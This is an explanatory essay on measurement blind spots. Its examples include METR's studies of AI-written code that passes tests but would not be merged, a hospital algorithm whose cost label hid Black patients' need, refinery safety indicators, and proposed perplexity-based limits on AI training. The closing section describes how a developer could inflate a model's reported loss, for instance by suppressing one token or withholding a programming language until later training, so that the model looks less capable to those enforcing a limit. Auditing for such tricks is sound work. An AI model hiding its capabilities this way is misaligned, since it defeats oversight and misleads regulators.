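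estimated total = (A's faults × B's faults) / shared faults = (20 × 15)/10 = 30

Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10, or 25 different faults, so about 5 remain unseen.

The result depends heavily on the overlap.

| Faults both found | Estimated total | Different faults found | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 27 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 50 | 29 | 21 |

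With numbers this small, chance can easily move the overlap by one or two faults, so the true number of unseen faults could be almost zero or 10 instead of about 5. The reviewers also have to agree on what counts as the same fault. If A writes "confusing menu" and B writes "billing option hangs up", someone has to decide whether those are one fault or two.

The method assumes that the two reviewers search independently, so that a fault found by one is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Reviewers who think alike break this assumption. Suppose there are 40 faults, 20 obvious and 20 subtle, and each reviewer finds 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Each finds 20 in all, and they will typically share about 14, mostly obvious ones, so the method estimates only 29 faults in total. Since they have found about 26 between them, they would conclude that about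 3 remain, when the real number is nearly 14.

Faults that neither reviewer can see are a worse problem. Suppose there are 30 ordinary faults and another 30 that only an electrician would notice, and neither reviewer is an electrician. A and B could still find 20 and 15 faults, with 10 in common, and estimate a total of 30. The electrical faults don't affect any number in the formula, so the estimate has its own blind spot. A third reviewer with the same training would make the estimate look more precise but would miss the same faults.

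The estimate will instead be too high if A mostly checks the wiring and B mostly checks the paperwork, because they will find few of the same faults even if each is thorough.

A new reviewer with a different background can check the estimate of how many faults remain. If the estimate is 5 and the new reviewer finds about half of all faults, they should find two or three that A and B missed. If they find 12, the estimate was far too low. Two AI models built on the same base model are a poor choice for A and B because they tend to share blind spots, which also makes them a poor jury.

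### What it means to find nothing

Sometimes a search finds no failures at all. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it does put a limit on how high the rate is likely to be. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

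(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 test calls without a failure, the manager can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of such calls fail. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 calls without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

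The rule shows that a long record without a disaster is weak evidence that the risk is low. A refinery that has run for 30 years without a major explosion could still have a yearly risk as high as 10%, even if its condition never changed during that time. The same arithmetic explains why automated cars must drive so far before their safety can be compared with that of human drivers. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, an automated fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher.

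The trials also have to be independent. If the manager makes 300 test calls over 10 days, and the fault affects every call on some days and none on others, the result is closer to 10 trials than 300. The limit is then about 26% of days. For so few trials, 3/n is a little too high, so solving the equation exactly is better. The rule also covers only the conditions the manager tested. If the fault occurs only at weekends, any number of calls on a Tuesday will miss it.

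Most importantly, each trial must be able to register the failure. A company could collect 30,000 survey replies with no complaints about the billing menu because the callers the menu cut off never received the survey. Applying the rule of three to those replies would give a very low but meaningless upper bound on the failure rate.

### Code that passes its tests

METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizon, has twice used expert review to look for blind spots in tests of AI-written code. Such tests can't easily check, for example, whether other programmers can read the code. METR was looking for programs that pass but shouldn't, which is the opposite of the error OpenAI found, where overly strict tests reject good code.

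In the first study, described in METR's *Research Update* (2025), an AI agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects without access to the tests. Its submissions passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including 4 that had passed, and judged that none was ready for the project to accept.

| Problem found in review | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
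|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests were useful for what they covered, since the main function worked in three of the four submissions that passed. But the other problems were about as common whether the code passed or failed, so passing seemed to give little information about documentation or formatting. Four submissions are too few to be sure. By the exact version of the rule of three, finding no acceptable code among four passes is consistent with a true acceptance rate as high as 53%.

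METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. The original programmers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for each task, so the agent's work could still have been useful.

The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was much larger and used better judges. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging it means accepting it.) METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, and 265 of those changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

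Maintainers can disagree about what good code is, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks. The share maintainers would accept was 35 points lower, or 24 points lower after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

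The adjustment is based on 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the 68%. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. If maintainers accept AI changes for about 21% of tasks, the adjusted score would be 38% at the low end of that range and 26% at the high end. Both are far below 56%, so chance in the human sample is very unlikely to explain the gap.

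METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check, it had maintainers review 31 such changes from 27 tasks, and found only one task where good work had failed the tests.

Some rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, so the tests had missed real bugs. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Test results alone could therefore hide differences that matter when choosing between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

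METR notes that the models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, so better instructions or a round of feedback might fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR found some evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when it included only the models that had been the best at their release. There is therefore solid evidence of a gap between acceptance and test scores, but not that the gap is growing.

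The gap matters more for some uses than for others. The hundreds of people who maintain a large project have good reason to insist on documentation. Someone who needs a script to rename some files once probably doesn't care about it, and the tests may cover nearly everything that matters to them.

### Right once or right every time

An average can also hide how failures are distributed. Suppose two AI models each answer 97% of questions correctly. One always fails the same 3% of questions, while the other has a 3% chance of failing any given question. Only the first model has weak points that a user can learn to avoid.

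Some scoring methods hide much more. A model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly will get it right at least once in five independent tries 99.8% of the time, but all five times only 17% of the time. A benchmark that counts the best of five tries would score the model as nearly perfect.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 544 questions that people find easy, some with images. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four that differ only slightly. The researchers asked 18 models each question more than once and compared the results within each family.

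The models almost always solved a question at least once in several tries, but their answers were substantially inconsistent when the researchers repeated a question or changed it slightly.

A model can have a high average and still be inconsistent. Suppose it answers 97% of 544 questions correctly on a single try, making about 16 mistakes, and the questions are grouped in families of four. It gets all four questions right in 88% of the families if the mistakes are in 16 different families, but in 97% if they are all in the same four. A consistency score can therefore be lower even when the single-try score is correct, because the mistakes may be spread across many kinds of easy question, and repeating the questions gives occasional mistakes more chances to appear.

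Which score to use depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone will catch it. The single-try score is fine for someone who asks a model for ideas and checks them. A score that requires the right answer every time is much closer to what a company needs if it wants a model to read thousands of meters with nobody checking.

On the exam, the models were inconsistent mainly in basic visual perception, where giving them more time to think helped only somewhat. A developer who tested the same models only on written questions could have run each one a thousand times and missed this weakness.

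## Bringing unmeasured failures into view

Once a search has found something the score can't detect, the manager has four options: change what the instrument measures, add a separate measure, report results by group, or state what the score leaves out and stop basing decisions on it alone. At the support desk, where callers cut off by the phone menu never receive the survey, the options might look like this.

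| Remedy | At the support desk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change what is measured | Survey everyone who phones, including callers who give up | New scores aren't comparable with old ones, and the new survey may miss something else |
| Add a separate measure | Count the calls that end before an agent answers | It costs more, and managers may ignore it or staff may game it |
| Report by group | Show businesses and households separately | It can't reveal a failure that affects no group's score |
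| State the limits | Label the score "callers who reached an agent" | It only helps if people read the label and act on it |

### How an accurate prediction missed sick patients

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals and insurers often use an algorithm to find candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

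The algorithm didn't use race, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

The cause was the label, the outcome that an algorithm learns to predict. The hospital wanted to find patients with the greatest medical need, but the algorithm predicted how much their care would cost the following year. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups: at the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

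Cost is a plausible stand-in for need because sicker patients usually receive more care, but an untreated illness costs an insurer nothing. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible reasons for the gap, including difficulty arranging transport, time off work or childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

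Suppose full treatment costs $2,000 a year for each condition. A patient with four conditions who gets full treatment costs $8,000, and so does a patient with five conditions who gets only 80% of the full treatment. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly will give both patients the same score, although the second is sicker. Treated illness is T1 here and untreated illness is T2, so more data would only make the algorithm better at predicting cost.

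### Changing what the algorithm predicts

To test the first remedy, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way but with different labels. One label was "avoidable" costs, which were those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
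|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new algorithm was a little worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme is also meant to save money.

The same study's better-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used how ill people turned out to be, which no algorithm can know in advance, so the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

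The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. After adjusting for their scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Later work supports the explanation but suggests that the repair is incomplete. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey* (2019) found the same kind of bias in models trained to predict high spending from nationally representative data. A count of chronic conditions has blind spots too. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) points out that a diabetes diagnosis depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor. A model trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes for every racial group, especially for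 Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If doctors also miss more of Black patients' other illnesses, the real gap at the hospital was probably wider than 4.8 to 3.8.

The programme can also distort the data that a future algorithm learns from. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) re-analysed the hospital's data and found that using cost to measure need produced different error rates for enrolled patients and for everyone else. One likely reason is that enrolled patients get more care, so they cost more even when they are no sicker.

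*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows that when an organisation has only cost data, leaving out some predictors can make its algorithm both fairer and more accurate about need. For example, living close to a specialist clinic might help predict spending but be only weakly related to illness, so including it would favour people who already have good access to care.

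*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic problem that the patients at highest risk may not be the ones the programme helps most. Suppose extra nursing lowers one patient's chance of a hospital stay from 60% to 55% and another's from 30% to 10%. A hospital that selected patients by a perfect measure of need would choose the first, but the second would benefit four times as much. The hospital could estimate the benefit by offering places at random to some eligible patients and comparing their outcomes with those of the rest. It might still decide to help the sickest first, but it would know how much benefit it was giving up.

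### Reporting results by group

Reporting the algorithm's results by race would have exposed the problem only with the right comparison. Predicted costs closely matched actual costs for each group. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score. Subgroup reporting therefore needs separate evidence about what the score is meant to track, which here was health.

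A sample of patients may be enough to spot a biased label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method for doing this, tested on the same hospital data. The test used 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, to choose between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as the label.

Small groups give noisy results, though, and a manager who checks many of them will probably find some gaps by chance. It helps to choose the groups beforehand and combine several months of data for the smallest ones.

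After finding a gap between groups, people still have to decide what to do about it. Many American cities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people most need housing. After evaluations found worse results for some groups, its developer announced that cities should phase it out, according to Liu and colleagues.

Another option is to adjust for differences in data quality. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a risk algorithm that relied on family history, which was less fully reported for Black participants. When the researchers added race to the algorithm, the share of Black participants in the top half of predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, and the predictions became better calibrated. Critics worry that race adjustments can move Black patients into lower-risk categories, where they get less screening.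 Either effect is possible, depending on the algorithm, so each adjustment needs its own check. Collecting better family histories would avoid the dispute, but it would take longer.

### Counting leaks as well as injuries

The refining industry chose a separate measure. After the Texas City disaster, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked the steelworkers' union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, to develop indicators of process safety. The union withdrew in 2009, complaining that the drafting committee was unbalanced, and API published the standard, *Recommended Practice 754*, in 2010. It is now in its third edition and has four tiers. The examples below use definitions from the *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), published by CCPS, an engineering body that coordinates its guidance with API's.

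| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A fire that costs $100,000 or more |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A fire that costs $2,500 to $100,000 |
| 3 | Near misses and challenges to safety systems | A tower overfills, but nothing escapes |
| 4 | How well the site manages safety | A safety valve is overdue for testing |

The indicators count a large enough gas leak even if nobody is nearby, so they cover much of what the injury rate at Texas City left out. They count a fall from a ladder only if something like a chemical release caused it.

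Rare events are still a problem. Companies report Tier 1 and Tier 2 events as a rate per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 full-time workers do in a year. API puts the 2025 Tier 1 rate for American refineries at 0.0574, or about one event a year for every 1,700 workers. *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754* (Gomez, 2012) estimated that about 80% of refineries had fewer than 1,000 employees. It warned that at many sites the figures could reliably show a change only if the rate at least doubled.

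Even a doubling of the event rate is easy to miss in one year. Suppose a refinery's expected number of Tier 1 events rises from one a year to two. If events occur independently, it still has a 41% chance of recording one or none that year. A refinery whose risk hasn't changed from one expected event a year will have three or more in about 8% of years, and may look as if it has suddenly become dangerous.

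The indicators are much more informative for the whole industry. AFPM, another trade association, lists 225 Tier 1 events at 105 refineries in 2011 and 92 at 95 refineries in 2022. Chance can't plausibly explain a fall that large. According to API, the five-year average rates for both tiers have dropped by about a third since 2012 but have levelled off recently.

Some recent figures may also reflect new definitions. In 2021 API and CCPS moved outdoor spills of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and stopped counting spills of moderate acids and bases in either tier. CCPS acknowledges that these changes may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount spilled.

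Tiers 3 and 4 should provide more data, since near misses and overdue tests are more common than fires. But companies use these tiers internally and can define the measures differently at each site, so outsiders can't use them to compare refineries. Nibarger (2012), speaking for the steelworkers, also objected that the public would see no figures for individual sites. The CSB accepted the standard and closed its recommendation in its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), but noted that regulators, community leaders and environmental groups had not helped to draft the standard. People outside the industry might have wanted it to count different things.

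People can also game the new measures. A manager who wants to avoid reporting a Tier 1 event might estimate the damage from a fire at $95,000, so an auditor should look for costs bunched just below $100,000. Near misses are even easier to hide, because often nobody outside the control room knows about them. If a bonus depends on having fewer near misses, staff can earn it by not reporting them. Gomez criticised the standard's weak protection for employees who do report them. A rising count may even be a good sign if people have become more willing to speak up, so the count is a poor basis for a bonus.

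### Whether the indicators predict disasters

CCPS describes Tier 2 events as a leading indicator of Tier 1 events, because a small leak can reveal a weakness that later causes a large one. This is plausible, but there is little evidence that such indicators predict major accidents. JPT's *Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries* summarises a review of 174 documents that found no well-documented relationship between indicators and major-accident risk. *Process safety indicators, a review of literature*, by Swuste, Theunissen and colleagues, likewise concluded that nobody had yet found a "silver bullet", and reported that researchers question the distinction between leading and lagging indicators.

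Staff surveys have given mixed results. Payne, Véchot and Ashraf (2023), in *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*, compared a 2018 survey of 748 employees at a Middle Eastern oil and gas company with 12 years of incident records. Departments' scores for general safety were not significantly related to recorded personal or process events. Scores for process safety were higher in departments that had suffered more process events in 2010, 2011 and 2013. The researchers think these departments may have improved after their accidents. If so, the survey recorded their response to past events, which is useful but doesn't warn of future ones. An earlier study of 62 chemical sites, which Payne and colleagues describe, found that process safety scores were related to events in the following year as well as the previous one, though most such events are far smaller than a disaster.

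The lack of proof is at most weak evidence that the indicators are useless. If 100 refineries each have a 1 in 500 chance of a major accident every year, they will have about two major accidents in a decade, far too few to test whether high-scoring sites are safer. The case for counting leaks rests mainly on engineering, since large fires often begin with a leak. That is a good reason to investigate every serious leak, but not to treat a low count as proof that a site is safe.

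### When an index hides the failing part

A manager with several measures may want to combine them into one number, known as a composite index. Suppose a refinery scores 95 out of 100 for training, record-keeping, emergency drills and housekeeping, but only 20 for maintenance. Its average is 80, the same as for a refinery that scores 80 for everything. Good drills can't make up for a safety valve that doesn't open, but in the average, a high score for drills offsets a low score for maintenance.

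The severity points in the refining indicators have a similar weakness. A Tier 1 event earns 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each of five categories, such as injuries and the cost of a fire, and companies add up the points to calculate a severity rate. The 2018 explosion and fire at the Husky refinery in Wisconsin injured 36 workers and caused over $550 million in damage, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Commends AFPM for Voluntary Action* (2026). That much damage earns 27 points for cost, the same as 27 minor releases at one point each. A company that had 40 one-point events last year and a single 27-point fire this year would appear to have improved, because its total fell from 40 to 27. The points are still better than counting every Tier 1 event equally, provided that companies publish the number of events and the worst one alongside the total.

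An index can penalise imbalance by using the geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. This gives the badly maintained refinery about 70 instead of 80. A stricter rule is to fail any site that scores below 50 in any area. But the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be low partly by chance, so assessors should repeat the measurement before penalising the site.

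The simplest solution is often to leave the measures separate. An index is useful when someone has to rank candidates, as the health algorithm does, but a refinery manager deciding what to repair needs to see the maintenance score of 20.

### Stating the limits and relying on judgement

A warning about a score's limits should be specific enough to change what someone does. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which a widely used hospital algorithm for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. From the warning "Two in three patients with sepsis get no alert", a doctor would know not to be reassured by the absence of an alert, but would learn very little from "Use with clinical judgement". Similarly, the health algorithm's score should have been called "predicted cost".

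Inspection or expert judgement is better than another number when the harm is rare but the conditions that lead to it are visible. A refinery may need years of Tier 1 data to show that it has become more dangerous. But if 10% of its safety valves are overdue for testing, an engineer who checks 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. Judgement is also useful when the instrument doesn't record a relevant fact about a case, such as that a patient has just lost the relative who looked after them, or when a process is so new that nobody knows what to count.

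Experts don't reliably correct a bad score, though. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could see patients' records and had discretion over whom to enrol, but their review did little to fix the problem. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random pick among patients with similar scores. By the researchers' test, that difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. The patients who enrolled cost less than a random selection would have, but were no sicker. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, and doctors may have been looking for patients who would cooperate or benefit.

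Judgement can also be inconsistent and hard to check. The maintainers who reviewed AI-written code accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already approved. The reviewers at Texas City had dismissed the possibility of the accident that later happened. Without a standard questionnaire, a homeless person's chance of housing may depend on who applied first or which caseworker they met. Abandoning a flawed score could therefore replace a bias that researchers can measure with one that nobody has measured.

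A hospital can make its doctors' opinions more useful by asking for them before the doctors see the score, so that the score doesn't influence them. It can have two doctors assess some of the same patients separately and see how often they agree. It should also record each time a doctor overrules the score, and why, and check a year later how those patients fared.

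## Judging a proposed metric: limits on AI training based on perplexity

The best time to look for a metric's failures is before anyone relies on it. The AI industry got a chance to do this on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

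### How perplexity works

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, but perplexity measures only the result of pretraining.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a test text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. This average is the loss, also known as log-perplexity, and

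perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, so the loss is 0.92 and the perplexity is about 2.5. The model is roughly as unsure as someone guessing between two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2.

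### What a limit has to get right

The proposed limits use perplexity to measure how capable finished models are and to decide when developers should stop training. Stopping a harmless model costs a company time and money, but letting through a model that nobody can monitor is worse, because the limit is mainly meant to prevent that. Perplexity therefore has to set an upper bound on what a permitted model can do, which is harder than showing roughly how fast the field is moving.

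There is a good case for trying a limit based on perplexity. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so loss could give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A benchmark can't do that, because it contains only the tasks its designers chose. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has also stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. And a developer can watch the loss fall during pretraining and stop before the model is finished.

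A limit on loss also has an advantage over the more familiar limit on computing power. A company that finds a more efficient way to pretrain can stay under a computing limit, but its lower loss will still show the improvement. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which was the reporting threshold in a US executive order that has since been revoked.

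*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling perplexity a natural metric to track and to set limits around. But *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki himself raised: losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to any specific danger, they leave out advances after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

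### Equal losses, unequal abilities

The omission of later training is a large blind spot, and it was the first objection Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised in his reply of 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

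He compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method described earlier to link many benchmarks on a single scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
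| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and the loss doesn't reflect this. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

The table also contains evidence in favour of loss. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the reasoning training that o1 and o3 received, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher than the other. So loss seems to reflect what pretraining contributes. In the terms used for the support desk, pretraining is T1 and later training is T2. The two probably aren't independent, because later training achieves more when pretraining is better.

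Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. This is a strong objection to the proposed limit, which needs an upper bound. A lower bound would be enough for a more modest rule requiring extra safety tests for every model below a certain loss, since few of those models would be weak. But a threshold of 0.89 would not have covered o3, so the rule would still need a second trigger for models that get their ability from later training.

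Regulators have had this problem before, with computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, and policy writers at Google DeepMind note that when the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of the computing used to train a model. Computing power was then a reasonable guide to capability, but reasoning training changed this because it adds a lot of ability for relatively little computing. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, although the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the computing used to pretrain GPT-4o. Epoch AI wasn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o, but the two models' nearly identical losses are consistent with this.

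Tools and extra time to think can make a model even more capable after all training has ended. A loss measured at the end of pretraining can't reflect those gains either.

### Whether a fixed limit keeps its meaning

This kind of blind spot also makes a metric lose meaning over time. If every developer gets better at later training, a model with a loss of 0.80 next year will be able to do more than one with the same loss today, so a fixed limit would become looser.

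Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how quickly this happens. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all with weights that anyone can download, and measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one. He then fitted a formula for their scores on the public Epoch Capabilities Index:

score = c + b × loss + d × release date

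The key estimate is d = 6.9 points, the yearly rise in the score among models with the same loss (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models with a fixed loss improved 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

If those rates continued under a limit, the best model allowed would gain about 14 points in two years instead of about 27. Ivanov concludes that capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. He adds that this might still be worthwhile and could even be the right amount of slowing.

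The estimate seems fairly solid for the models he tested. The formula explains about 90% of the variation in their scores, and the estimate hardly changes whether he measures loss on code, web pages or miscellaneous text. But he tested only 19 models, and the estimate changes more when he looks at a single company's models.

Ivanov says it is "far from given" that the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's, especially once a limit is in force. The 52% comes from years when companies were free to improve both stages of training. Under a limit, they would move people and computers to the later stages, which could speed up progress at a fixed loss. But later training might run out of improvements if it always had to start from a pretrained model of the same quality. Open-weight developers can also learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, which the leading companies can't do.

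For closed models, 6.9 points a year could be too low. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. They came out over about eight months, so the gain was equivalent to 15 points a year. This is weak evidence, because it covers three models from one company at a time when reasoning training was new, and Anthropic's version of the index may not match the public one exactly.

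The relationship between loss and capability may also have changed in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so models would reach a limit based on the old trend much sooner than expected.

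It is unclear how long the faster rate will last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and then applied two years of research at once. If so, some of the acceleration was catching up. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the curve's shape could be an artefact, since OpenAI measures loss on code and newer models train on more code. Ivanov's results with other kinds of text make this less likely, but they come from different models. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

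Capability scores didn't speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note in which METR suggests this is because models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, such as written reasoning, and loss doesn't capture that difference. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports.

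The hypothesis would fit the longer history. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period must have come from training after pretraining. If pretraining then became the main source of gains in 2026, capability could have risen steadily while loss suddenly began falling faster. The two scales may also be hard to compare. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that equal steps on either one needn't be equal gains in ability, so a bend in one curve doesn't have to appear in the other.

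The remedy is to recheck the relationship regularly and, when it changes, move the limit. The original agreement should include the rule for moving the limit. Otherwise, every adjustment will start a new negotiation between companies that know which of them it will hurt.

### When a developer wants a worse score

Companies that compete on a leaderboard want to look more capable than they are. Under a limit, a company that wants to keep training would want to look less capable than it is, so G, the part of the score that doesn't reflect the target, would raise the loss.

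According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan argues that a company could easily adjust its training to make the reported loss worse without making the model worse, at almost no cost. Changing the format of the test text could have a similar effect.

Both Ivanov and Larsen et al. illustrate the problem with a model that never writes the letter Z. If the model gives a token zero probability and that token appears in the test, its loss is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. A company could game the metric less obviously by training a model to give a one-in-a-billion probability to a token that makes up 1% of the test text. Each appearance would contribute −ln(10⁻⁹), or about 20.7, so together they would add about 0.2 to the average loss. A model with a real loss of 0.70 would then have a measured loss of about 0.90 and look slightly better than GPT-4.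 The company could restore the missing token in later training, when nobody measures the loss.

An auditor would catch this version easily by listing the loss for each token, because a single token would account for almost a quarter of the total. A company that left one programming language out of pretraining and taught it to the model afterwards would be harder to catch. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the company had hidden.

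Some cases would be hard to judge even with full access. A company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once and end up with a worse loss on the standard test. Larsen and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether such a change counts as gaming. The company could have a good technical reason for it and also know that it makes the limit easier to meet.

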